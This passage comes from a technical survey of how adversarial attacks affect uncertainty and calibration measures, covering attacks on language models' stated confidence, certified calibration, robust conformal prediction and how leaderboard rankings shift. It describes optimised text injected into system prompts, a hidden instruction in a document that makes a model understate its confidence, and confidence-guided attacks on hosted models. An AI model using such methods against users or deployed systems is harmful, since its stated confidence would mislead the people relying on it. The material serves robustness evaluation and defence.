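Obadinma and Zhu tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-3.5, with a smaller set of attacks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several facts). They asked for confidence in four ways:

- The plain method asks for an answer and a number.
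- The step-by-step method asks the model to reason first.
- The averaged method takes three step-by-step responses, keeps the most common answer and averages the three numbers.
- The multi-step method asks for a confidence at every step and takes the geometric mean. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.62, while their ordinary average is 0.70, so a single doubtful step has a large effect.

Stated confidence does not always behave like a probability. With the plain method, Llama-3-8B had a mean confidence of 43.2 per cent on StrategyQA. The questions are true-or-false, so if this figure were the probability of being right, the opposite answer would be more likely to be correct.

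Four of the attacks make small changes to the text and keep those that lower the stated confidence. One replaces words with synonyms, another also alters characters, a third randomly replaces, swaps or deletes words, and the fourth adds typos. These attacks stop when the answer changes, so the final confidence often belongs to a different answer from the original. The calibration attacks on image classifiers in a study Obadinma led a year earlier preserved the answer.

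Across both main models, all three datasets and all four methods, the synonym attack on the question lowered mean confidence by 5.8 points and random word changes lowered it by 7.6. The random word changes also altered 42 per cent of the originally correct answers and 74 per cent of the incorrect ones. Changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) had a larger effect than changes to the question. With the plain and step-by-step methods, random word changes lowered confidence by 11.2 points when made in the system prompt and by 4.8 when made in the question.

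The next table gives the drop in mean confidence for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets from the published results:

| Method | Synonyms | Synonyms and characters | Random word changes | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Plain | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Averaged | 8.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Multi-step | 13.3 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 5.1 |

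The multi-step method is the least stable under three of the attacks and the most stable under typos. The method rankings under synonyms and typos have a Spearman correlation of −0.4, though this is based on only four methods. The plain method's poor results come mostly from StrategyQA, where its drops range from 17 to 23 points. The multi-step method's stability under typos does not carry over to GPT-3.5, where it lost the most confidence under all four attacks, including about 30 points under typos on StrategyQA.

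Stable confidence can be misleading when accuracy falls. Obadinma and Zhu also tested film reviews that earlier researchers had altered to make models mislabel them, without trying to change confidence. With the plain method, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100 to 86.3 per cent, while its mean confidence fell only from 92.7 to 90.4. Obadinma and Zhu call the methods generally robust to such attacks, but the model went from 7 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. In another test, removing most of the words in a question changed average confidence by less than 15 points.

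### Added text that reverses the order of models

The other two attacks add text to the system prompt, so that one addition affects every later question. A search program tries many candidates and keeps those that lower confidence most. One version produces lists of words, the other natural sentences. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added random words related to confidence. These are averages over all datasets and methods:

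| Added text | Drop in confidence, Llama-3-8B | Drop in confidence, GPT-3.5 | Right answers changed, Llama-3-8B | Right answers changed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 0.8 | 45.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 | 1.6 | 55.9% | 6.9% |
| Optimised sentences | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.2% | 6.5% |

GPT-3.5 is more stable against optimised words, and Llama-3-8B is more stable against optimised sentences. The order can therefore reverse between types of attack, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. The searches are also partly random, so another run could find stronger or weaker text. In the control, random words changed almost as many of Llama-3-8B's right answers as optimised words did, so most of that effect did not depend on finding a good attack.

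Some of the largest effects may come from how the study extracted answers from the models' output. With the step-by-step method, typos changed every answer that Llama-3-8B had got right on TruthfulQA, but the published percentages are consistent with only 7 right answers out of 200. The model got 126 right with the plain method, and guessing among four options would get about 50. The extraction program probably failed on many of the step-by-step responses. When it found no answer or no number, it recorded "none of the above" and a confidence of one divided by the number of options, which is 25 per cent here. An attack that only disrupted a response's format could therefore count as a changed answer and a large loss of confidence. The biggest drop from optimised words, 29.5 points, occurred with the same model, dataset and method.

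The study's main measures are mean confidence and changed answers, which do not show whether right answers still have higher confidence than wrong ones. Obadinma and Zhu report that the attacks caused notable underconfidence. They also found that stated confidence and token probabilities diverged further on attacked inputs.

### Defences that disturb the estimate

The defences came from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. Obadinma and Zhu tested the defences on Llama-3-8B against the optimised sentences. One defence paraphrases the prompt before the model reads it. On MedMCQA with the plain method, the attack alone lowered mean confidence by 0.9 points. After paraphrasing, confidence on the attacked prompts was 34.5 points below its original level. On StrategyQA, paraphrasing unattacked prompts raised confidence by 24.8 points.

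SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the prompt, altered the stated confidence on at least 71 per cent of unattacked questions in every test. Two filters meant to block suspicious text, one of which looks for improbable wording, let most attacked prompts through in most cases. Neither asking for the confidence in a separate query nor using phrases such as "fairly certain" instead of numbers helped much.

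The two rewriting defences work poorly because rewriting changes a prompt's wording, and stated confidence is sensitive to wording. This problem is not specific to these attacks. A jailbreak defence succeeds if the response to the rewritten prompt is harmless, however it is worded, whereas a confidence estimate has to keep nearly the same value.

### Stated confidence as a guide for the attacker

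An attacker who wants a wrong answer from a hosted model can usually see only whether the answer has changed, not whether a failed attempt came close. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) showed that the attacker can get this information by asking the model for its confidence, because a drop suggests that the attempt brought the model closer to a wrong answer.

They tested their attack on two open models and three text-classification datasets. Compared with SSPAttack, the strongest earlier attack that used only the predicted labels, it succeeded more often, used fewer queries and kept the text closer to the original. The attack did not need perfectly calibrated confidence, and the model expressed its confidence in only five levels, so rounding the numbers would not necessarily remove the signal. Withholding confidence altogether would remove it, but would also deprive honest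 users of the estimate.

Asking a model for its confidence can change its behaviour, even if the confidence score is never used. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested how well models kept to their answers when a conversation partner tried to persuade them otherwise. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models were easier to persuade when they were also asked for a confidence score. Results from evaluations that ask for confidence are therefore not strictly comparable with results from those that don't.

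### A budget for changes of wording

A perturbation budget of 8/255 defines exactly which images an attacker may use, and a program can check whether an image is within it. No norm defines which edits to a question preserve its meaning. Deleting "not" changes one word and reverses the question, while ten typos may leave its meaning clear.

Obadinma and Zhu used another neural network to turn the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, and rejected changes that brought the similarity of the two lists below 80 per cent. This rule depends on how well that network captures meaning. If deleting a word changes the question's meaning but passes the similarity check, a new answer may be correct, yet the benchmark would count it against the model. Halving the limit to 40 per cent made the attacks only slightly stronger on MedMCQA, so the similarity rule was probably not their main constraint.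 A weak search is a more likely one, since the typo attack, for instance, made at most 25 attempts per question. As with PGD on images, the measured stability is an upper limit on the true stability.

Other studies set different limits on what an attack may change. Formento and colleagues allowed at most five words to be replaced with synonyms. The test design in *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses changes to questions that preserve the correct answer. Each rule permits texts that the others would forbid, so attacks in two benchmarks can differ greatly in strength even when both are described as preserving meaning.

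An attacker can also change a model's stated confidence by adding text to the instructions. In one test, a direct request for low confidence, placed next to the question, lowered the plain method's mean confidence by 61 points on Llama-3-8B and 63 on GPT-3.5, far more than any optimised attack did. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who wrote the request. The model is working as intended if the request came from its operator, but its stated confidence may mislead the user if the request was hidden in a document. A threat model for text therefore has to specify which parts of the prompt the attacker can write, as well as how much the attacker can change.

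Models that also accept images allow a cleaner test. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models by altering only the image, within 8/255, and required the written answer to stay the same, character for character. Their main results concern confidence signals computed from token probabilities or internal states, not stated confidence. Across models and datasets, the median AUROC of seven signals was between 0.72 and 0.83 without an attack and at most 0.09 with one.

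Like Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE, this attack requires knowledge of which answers are correct. A version without that knowledge lowered high confidences and raised low ones, and still brought the median AUROC of the two signals tested to between 0.29 and 0.44. On the GQA dataset, Gemma-3-12B had the lowest median of the four models without an attack and the highest under the stronger version, but this lead has no practical value because its median of 0.06 is still far below chance. A separate model that checked the answers remained reliable only while the attacker had no access to it.

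### Rankings since 2025

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to ranking uncertainty estimates for text under attack. It compares 19 methods, including stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement, on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. It scores each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 when the method rejects answers at random and 1 when it rejects all the wrong ones first.

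Bakman and colleagues found that typos and earlier conversation did little harm to most methods. An added instruction that encouraged overconfidence did much more harm, especially to methods based on token probabilities on GPT-4o-mini. Methods based on agreement resisted it better, but this does not show that they are robust in general, because the study used only one attack prompt per model and no attack aimed specifically at agreement. Obadinma and Zhu pushed confidence down rather than up, so the two studies' rankings cannot be used to confirm each other.

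Even without an attack, thresholds on stated confidence can be unreliable. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on one set of questions, then measured the share caught on another set from the same dataset. On Llama-3-8B, stated confidence missed the target by 17 percentage points on average, while 17 of the other 18 methods missed it by less than 5. A likely reason is that models state few distinct values and rarely state low ones. If a model states 80 or 90 per cent for nearly every answer, no threshold can flag exactly a third of them.

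Recent evaluations cover newer models, but most do not include an attacker who searches for the worst input. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) measures whether uncertainty rises when images or questions are altered in set ways, and finds a clear rise more often for images than for text. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests uncertainty estimates for four models on altered factual questions. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public leaderboard of language-model uncertainty that includes an attacker.

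Such a leaderboard would be harder to maintain than RobustBench, where anyone can download a network and test it again years later. Obadinma and Zhu ran the GPT models through OpenAI's interface, and a company can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time. If an old attack stops working, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or has only changed enough to need a new attack search. Repeating the unattacked test and the search on each new version would help, but it would take many queries. The 2025 scores describe GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama-3 models, and there is no good basis for applying them to the models people use now.

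## Proven bounds on calibration and prediction sets

For both text and images, a score measured under attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a perturbation that nobody tried could make the score worse. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can push the score past a stated value.

Suppose a classifier gets 62 per cent of images right under the strongest known attack, and a certificate guarantees 55 per cent. Its true worst-case accuracy lies between these bounds, and a better attack or a tighter proof can only narrow the range. If a second classifier has bounds of 50 and 58 per cent, the ranges overlap, so we can't tell which model is more robust, even though the first has the higher value for both bounds. For ECE, where lower is better, the attack gives the lower bound on the worst case and the certificate gives the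 upper bound.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that an input can fail certification and still be robust, because the proof may be too loose to show it.

### Randomized smoothing

Most of the certificates below use randomized smoothing, in the form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version that takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

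1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy.
2. Classify each copy with the original network. The class with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's prediction.
3. Estimate the winning class's share of the votes. Because the number of copies is finite, use a cautious value p that the true share exceeds with high probability, such as 99.9 per cent.
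4. Calculate how far an attacker could lower this share. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r leaves it at no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
5. If the result is above one half, no perturbation of size r can change the winning class. The largest such r, the certified radius, is σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If the share is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64. Under a perturbation of size 0.25, the share stays between 0.78 and 0.96.

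The proof works because the noise around the original image overlaps heavily with the noise around a slightly perturbed one. It uses only the vote share, the noise level and the size of the perturbation, so it applies to any network, and gradient masking cannot inflate the result. However, it covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9 per cent certainty, the largest possible radius is 0.75 for 100 copies and 1.35 for 2,000, even if every copy votes for the same class. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 copies per image on a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. Its certified accuracy was 53.6 per cent at radius 0.25 and 41.1 per cent at radius 0.75.

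### From confidence ranges to a bound on calibration

A certificate for the predicted label does not limit how much an attack can change the model's confidence. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised the ECE of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 3.7 to 47.2 per cent at a budget of 2/255 without changing any labels. The ECE of an adversarially trained version rose much less, from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network ended with a higher ECE than the standard one, 25.6 against 18.8 per cent, because its ECE was already 20.7 per cent before the attack. Emde and colleagues add that many operators monitor calibration, so an attacker who damages it could cause them to take a model out of service.

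Their certificate starts from the smoothed classifier's confidence, which is an average over the noisy copies. The formula in step 4 also limits how far an attack can move the average of any score between 0 and 1, so it gives a range for the confidence on each image. Applied to four invented predictions, with a perturbation a quarter the size of σ, it gives these ranges:

| Prediction | Confidence | Range under attack | Worst value for the Brier score |
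|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.85 |
| right | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.72 |
| right | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.61 |
| wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.69 |

Emde and colleagues use a simple version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right prediction or 0 for a wrong one. The predicted label cannot change within the certified radius, so the score is worst when every right prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong one has the highest. In this example, the score rises from 0.125 to 0.18. This is the exact maximum for the given ranges, although an attacker may not be able to reach the ends of those ranges on the actual network. The same values also bound AUROC. Only the third right prediction can fall below the wrong one in confidence, so AUROC cannot drop below 2/3.

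ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score because it averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before measuring the gap between them. Suppose one right and one wrong prediction both have confidence 0.7, which an attack can move anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier score is worst when the right prediction falls to 0.6 and the wrong one rises to 0.8. If both stay in the same bin, their average confidence is still 0.7 and their accuracy 0.5, so the ECE remains 0.2. Raising both to 0.8 would increase it to 0.3. If a bin boundary lies at 0.7, however, moving them apart puts them in different bins and raises the ECE to 0.6.

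An exact bound would therefore have to account for every way of sorting the predictions into bins. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which each prediction's bin and confidence are chosen together, and solve it approximately. Their solver found calibration errors up to about 20 percentage points higher than gradient ascent did. However, like a weak attack, a search for a maximum can stop too early and return too low a value, so the result, the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE), is an estimate of the worst case and not a proven bound.

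Emde and colleagues then fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on perturbations that worsen either the Brier score or the ACCE. The table gives the best ACCE for each training method, in per cent, among networks within three points of the highest certified accuracy:

| | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 83–86 | 74–78 | 56–59 | 35–38 |
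| Adversarial training only | 10.9 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on Brier attacks | 10.0 | 27.1 | 41.3 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on ACCE attacks | 10.1 | 27.2 | 42.2 | 47.1 |

Fine-tuning makes little difference at small radii but a clear difference at radii of 0.5 and above. Part of the gain could come from selection, since Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings of each fine-tuning method on every starting network. But they report that further ordinary adversarial training did not achieve the same calibration. On ImageNet the gains were only 1 to 2 per cent.

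Even the best value at radius 1.00 allows confidence and accuracy to differ by 47 percentage points on average, a bound too loose to be useful to a hospital. The value also excludes many images, because the method certifies calibration only where it can certify the label. A network could lower its ACCE by failing to certify its hardest images, so the ACCE means little without the certified accuracy.

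The ranking of models depends on the radius here too. On ImageNet, networks with little smoothing noise had the best certified Brier scores at small radii, and networks with more noise had the best ones at large radii.

### Certified and wrong

Kopetzki and colleagues used randomized smoothing to test whether Dirichlet-based models reliably separate familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (house numbers). They set a threshold on each model's differential entropy, which turned the uncertainty estimate into a classifier with two classes, and then certified its decisions. These are the percentages of images that each model classified correctly with a certificate, using noise of 0.1:

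| Model | Familiar, ordinary training | Unfamiliar, ordinary training | Familiar, trained on noise | Unfamiliar, trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| DDNet | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| EvNet | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |
| PostNet | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |

With ordinary training, the models' ranking on unfamiliar images is the exact reverse of their ranking on familiar ones. A detector that called every image familiar would score 100 on familiar images and 0 on unfamiliar ones, and its certified radius would be unlimited because its answer would never change. At a noise level of 0.5, PriorNet got exactly these scores, and PostNet got the reverse.

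Averaging the two percentages is therefore more informative, and gives such a constant detector a score of 50. By this measure, PostNet scores 61, EvNet 54, DDNet 46 and PriorNet 43 after ordinary training. After training on noisy images, PostNet, EvNet and DDNet score between 75 and 79, while PriorNet scores only about 50. The models with ordinary training had probably never seen such noise, and the noise may have pushed the entropy of both kinds of image to the same side of the threshold.

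Kopetzki and colleagues also counted errors that were certified to persist under small perturbations. After ordinary training, PostNet made such errors on 74.9 per cent of the familiar images, marking them as unfamiliar. A benchmark that reported only the certified radius would score these errors as highly as correct answers with the same radius.

### Conformal prediction and why attacks break it

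A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of classes, with larger sets indicating more uncertainty. Conformal prediction builds such sets from any classifier so that they contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. This rate is called the coverage.

1. Set aside labelled calibration images that the network has not trained on.
2. Give each one a score equal to 1 minus the probability of its true class, so that a high score means a poor fit.
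3. Sort the scores and take a threshold that about 90 per cent of them do not exceed. With 99 images, this is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new image, calculate the same score for every class, and include each class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.82, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.18. The class probabilities for the cat photograph in the opening section are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so its set contains cat and dog.

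The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets. It requires the new image to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that its true-class score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. An attack breaks this condition. If the attacker lowers the probability of cat below 0.18, the set no longer contains the true class.

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured how much PGD attacks reduce the coverage of conformal prediction sets. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.125, coverage fell from the intended 90 per cent to 27.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 29.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. With a budget of 0.25, it fell to 38.0 per cent on ImageNet.

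Randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) is a defence that averages each score over noisy copies of the input and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. A perturbation of size δ can raise this transformed score by at most δ/σ, so RSCP raises the threshold by δ/σ. If the true class's score was within the old threshold before the attack, it is therefore within the new one afterward.

With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the threshold in the cat example rises by 0.5 on the new scale, which takes it from 0.82 to 0.92 on the original scale. A class then needs an average probability of at least 0.08 to enter the set. If the cat photograph's probabilities are averages over noisy copies, the set also includes fox, so it contains all three classes and is uninformative.

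Gendler and colleagues also tested the smoothed scores with the original threshold. Measured coverage under attack was 86.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, 87.1 on CIFAR-100 and 88.1 on ImageNet. Their calculated lower limit on coverage for this version was somewhat below these values, and the true worst case lies between the two. With the raised threshold, measured coverage was slightly above 90 per cent on all three datasets.

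The raised threshold enlarges the prediction sets even on clean images, where coverage exceeds the target. To keep the sets small, Gendler and colleagues trained the networks on noisy images, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.9 to 75.2 per cent. Without this training, the CIFAR-10 sets contained 9 of the 10 classes on average at σ = 0.5.

### Repairing the guarantee and shrinking the sets

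RSCP's proof assumes exact averages, but Gendler and colleagues estimated them from 64 to 256 noisy copies and left the resulting error for later work. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that the guarantee does not hold in practice without a correction. Their version, RSCP+, allows for an error of

b = √(−ln β / (2N))

in each average, where N is the number of copies and β is the accepted chance of a larger error. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. In the cat example, the corrected limit starts at 0.82, rises to 0.936 for the first estimate, to 0.978 for the attack and to 1.09 for the second estimate. No score can exceed 1, so every class enters every set.

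In the experiments, RSCP+ alone also gave sets containing every class, with 10 classes on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise notes that the corrected method often produces trivial sets.

Yan and colleagues made the prediction sets smaller by rescaling the scores, without changing their order, so that fewer lie just above the original threshold. Raising the threshold then admits fewer extra classes. The average set shrank to 2.3 classes on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100, or 18.3 on CIFAR-100 with additional training. On ImageNet, the average was 59.1 classes with a tighter error formula.

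Once the proof fixes the coverage, an evaluator can rank methods by set size, but only if the methods use the same budget and the same number of copies. On CIFAR-10, increasing the copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced Yan and colleagues' average set size from 2.29 to 1.82 classes. A method could therefore lead a ranking just because its developers used more computation.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) produces small prediction sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 noisy copies, while earlier methods typically needed around 10,000. It needs fewer because it counts the copies that give a class a sufficiently good score, instead of averaging the scores. A class enters the set if the share of such copies is large enough. If the required share is 60 per cent without an attacker, the formula in step 4 lowers it to 40 per cent for a perturbation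 half the size of σ. One such calculation covers all images, whereas earlier methods needed at least one per calibration or test image.

Other methods save computation by weakening the guarantee. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of the input, and its coverage holds on average over the random noise. If the noise were fixed, an attacker could break the coverage guarantee. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) avoids sampling at test time but replaces RSCP's worst-case guarantee with probabilistic robustness.

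### Other norms, changed data and the cost of a proof

The smoothing certificates for images described above cover ℓ2 perturbations, while many attack suites use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about 14 times the budget of Gendler and colleagues. Even at the smaller radius of 1.00, the networks of Emde and colleagues had a certified accuracy below 40 per cent. An evaluator therefore cannot combine a typical certified score and a typical attacked score into one range, because their threat models differ.

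Smoothing with other kinds of noise can cover other changes, including edits to text. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 89.3 per cent of the predictions of a news-topic classifier against one edited token, but only 14.6 per cent against five. A certificate does not cover changes larger than its radius, so the operator has to know in advance how large a change the attacker can make.

Conformal guarantees also depend on the calibration data resembling the data on which the prediction sets are used. If an operator calibrates on photographs from one hospital and uses the sets at another, coverage can fall without any attack. A coverage of 90 per cent is also an average, so it can be lower for some classes. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Gendler and colleagues, some classes fell below the target with the score described above. An alternative score gave steadier coverage across classes but larger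 sets.

Computing time is the remaining obstacle, although running the copies in parallel reduces it. Gendler and colleagues needed 0.44 seconds per ImageNet photograph with 64 copies, compared with 0.10 seconds for ordinary conformal prediction. Networks with built-in limits on their sensitivity need only one pass per image, but the best one Zargarbashi and colleagues list had a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent on ImageNet at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1 per cent for smoothing.

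Zargarbashi and colleagues propose replacing most of the smoothing with a test that takes little compute. They run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. A new image passes if the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above this threshold. The test guarantees that, on average, an attacker can change the label and still pass for at most 5 per cent of inputs.

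At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, this test approved 56.1 per cent of images with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Full smoothing certified 70.1 per cent with 2,000 passes. The gap was wider at radius 0.5, where the test approved 29.0 per cent and full smoothing certified 54.7 per cent.

Running full smoothing only on the images that failed the test raised the share to 72.4 per cent with 829 passes. This is higher than with full smoothing alone, but it does not indicate a more robust model. The extra approved images are ones that full smoothing could not certify, and some of them can be wrong under the 5 per cent allowance. Because the allowance is an average, the errors can be concentrated in a few classes.

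## How the order of models changes with the attack suite

The evaluations in the earlier sections rank different models, so their leaderboards can't be compared directly. Within each evaluation, though, the published scores can be used to compare two rankings of the same models, such as those before and after an attack.

| Evaluation | Objective of the attacks | Budget | Measure | How scores are combined | Spearman correlation of two orders |
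|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopetzki and colleagues | wrong label | ℓ2, 0.1 to 4 | AUC-PR | separate scores | −1, unattacked and radius 0.5 (4 models) |
| Galil and El-Yaniv | less confidence when right, more when wrong | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | AURC | separate scores | 0.3, unattacked and black-box at 0.005 (5 models) |
| Obadinma and colleagues | higher, lower or random confidence, same label | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ECE, KS error | separate scores | 0.47 black-box and −0.13 white-box, underconfidence and overconfidence (9 models) |
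| Feng and colleagues | wrong label, in one attack also low entropy | ℓ∞, 0.3 on MNIST | average selective accuracy | separate scores | −0.2, FGSM and PGD+ (4 methods) |
| Ledda and colleagues (2024) | higher and lower entropy | ℓ∞, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | mean uncertainty span | range for each image, then an average | 0.43, accuracy under attack and mean span (15 models) |
| Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues | wrong label | ℓ∞, 4/255 on ImageNet for PGD | AUROC | separate scores | −0.19, PGD and DeepFool (16 detectors) |
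| Mirzaei and colleagues | the detector's score | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AUROC | one strong attack | −0.68, unattacked and PGD (7 methods) |
| Li, Chang and Chen | standard library attacks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AUROC | average over clean images and five attacks | 0.5, unattacked and average (3 defences) |
| Obadinma and Zhu | lower stated confidence | text similarity of at least 80% | drop in mean confidence | separate scores | −0.4, synonyms and typos (4 methods) |

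The table overstates how unstable rankings are because it shows contrasting pairs. Some orders in the same evaluations hardly change. Galil and El-Yaniv's five networks keep their order under the white-box attack at 0.005, and nine models rank almost identically under the black-box underconfidence and random confidence attacks (correlation 0.97). Extreme correlations are also more likely to arise by chance in small groups. With four models, a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of being an exact reversal. The table's three comparisons with nine or more models are better evidence, and their correlations lie between −0.19 and 0.47.

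Only two of the nine evaluations combine several attacks into one score. Neither uses the worst result over a suite, which is how RobustBench scores accuracy.

### Two models under two attacks

Suppose a benchmark runs two attacks on two models, and higher scores are better:

| | First attack | Second attack | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 55 |

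A leads under the first attack alone, while B leads on the average and on the worst case.

The average depends on how many versions of each attack the suite contains. If the evaluator adds a near-copy of the first attack, on which the models again score 70 and 60, the averages become 60 for A and 58.3 for B, and A moves ahead. A leads whenever attacks of the first kind have more than 60 per cent of the weight. An evaluator who weights all attacks equally is therefore also making an assumption about what attackers will do.

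Adding a near-copy of an attack to the suite does not change a model's worst-case score, but comparing two models by that score is fair only if the attacks work equally well on both. If misleading gradients prevented the attacks from finding perturbations that would reduce B's score to 35, B would still rank first even though A was more robust. Kang2021Stable probably tops the uncertainty leaderboard for this reason, and faulty attacks also supported the claim that Bayesian networks are robust.

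The two attacks could also be the same attack at a small and a large radius. Model A then starts higher and falls faster, so the models' curves cross, as they did for the Dirichlet-based models. If the attacks have opposite objectives, the average across the two attacks has no clear meaning. A hospital concerned mainly about hidden errors should compare the models under the overconfidence attack.

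### Worst cases for one image and for a dataset

For accuracy, an evaluator can combine attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, since a real attacker could choose a different attack for each image. The combined accuracy can be much lower than the accuracy under the strongest single attack. If the scores in the example are accuracies, A classifies between 10 and 40 per cent of the images correctly under both attacks, depending on how much the errors overlap. For B, the range is 15 to 55 per cent. B's lead on the worst single attack could therefore disappear, and checking this would require results for each image.

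This method does not work for every uncertainty measure. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions, each with a confidence of 0.70, and three are right and one is wrong. One attack can lower any of these confidences to 0.62, and another can raise any of them to 0.78. The predicted labels stay the same, and all these confidences fall in the same ECE bin, from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Perturbations used | Three right predictions | Wrong prediction | ECE | Brier score |
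|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Underconfidence for all | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Overconfidence for all | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| The worse one for each image | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The perturbation in the last row moves each confidence further from its correct value, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This gives the highest Brier score, because the Brier score averages the errors of individual predictions. It doesn't give the highest ECE, because raising the wrong prediction's confidence moves the bin's average confidence back toward its accuracy. To maximise ECE, the attacker has to lower the wrong prediction's confidence too, although this makes that confidence more accurate. If three predictions were wrong and one right, raising every confidence would maximise ECE.

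Choosing the worse perturbation for each image still gives an upper limit on ECE, because ECE cannot exceed the average individual error. But in the example that limit is 0.48, far above the true maximum of 0.13.

The errors stop cancelling out if the attacker can move the confidences far enough to put right and wrong predictions in different bins. Obadinma and colleagues assume the attacker can do this when they calculate the highest possible ECE, but under a small budget, many confidences cannot move that far.

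AUROC is simple while the labels stay fixed, because the attacker should always lower the confidence of right predictions and raise that of wrong ones. The problem arises when an attack can also change the label. Suppose an underconfidence attack leaves an image correctly classified with a confidence of 0.60, while a label attack makes it wrong with a confidence of 0.65. The AUROC then depends on the other predictions:

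| Other predictions | AUROC after the underconfidence attack | AUROC after the label attack |
|---|---|---|
| right at 0.90, wrong at 0.70 | 0.5 | 1 |
| right at 0.62, wrong at 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |

A suite that kept every successful label attack, as AutoAttack does, would give a perfect AUROC in the first row, even though the underconfidence attack reduces it to chance level.

AUGRC, the measure that Traub and colleagues propose, combines the error rate with the ranking of predictions by confidence. It averages, over all levels of coverage, the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. The damage a perturbation does again depends on the other images, but which perturbation is worst does not. If an attack can make the label wrong, the worst outcome is a wrong label with the highest confidence the attacker can reach. This is because whenever the system accepts such a prediction,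 it adds one error and displaces at most one other error. If no attack can make the label wrong, the worst outcome is a correct prediction with the lowest possible confidence.

An evaluator can therefore find the worst AUGRC over a suite's perturbations by considering each image separately, and the same argument holds for AURC. AutoAttack's standard output is not enough for this because the attack does not search for the most confident error.

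### Rank changes on accuracy leaderboards

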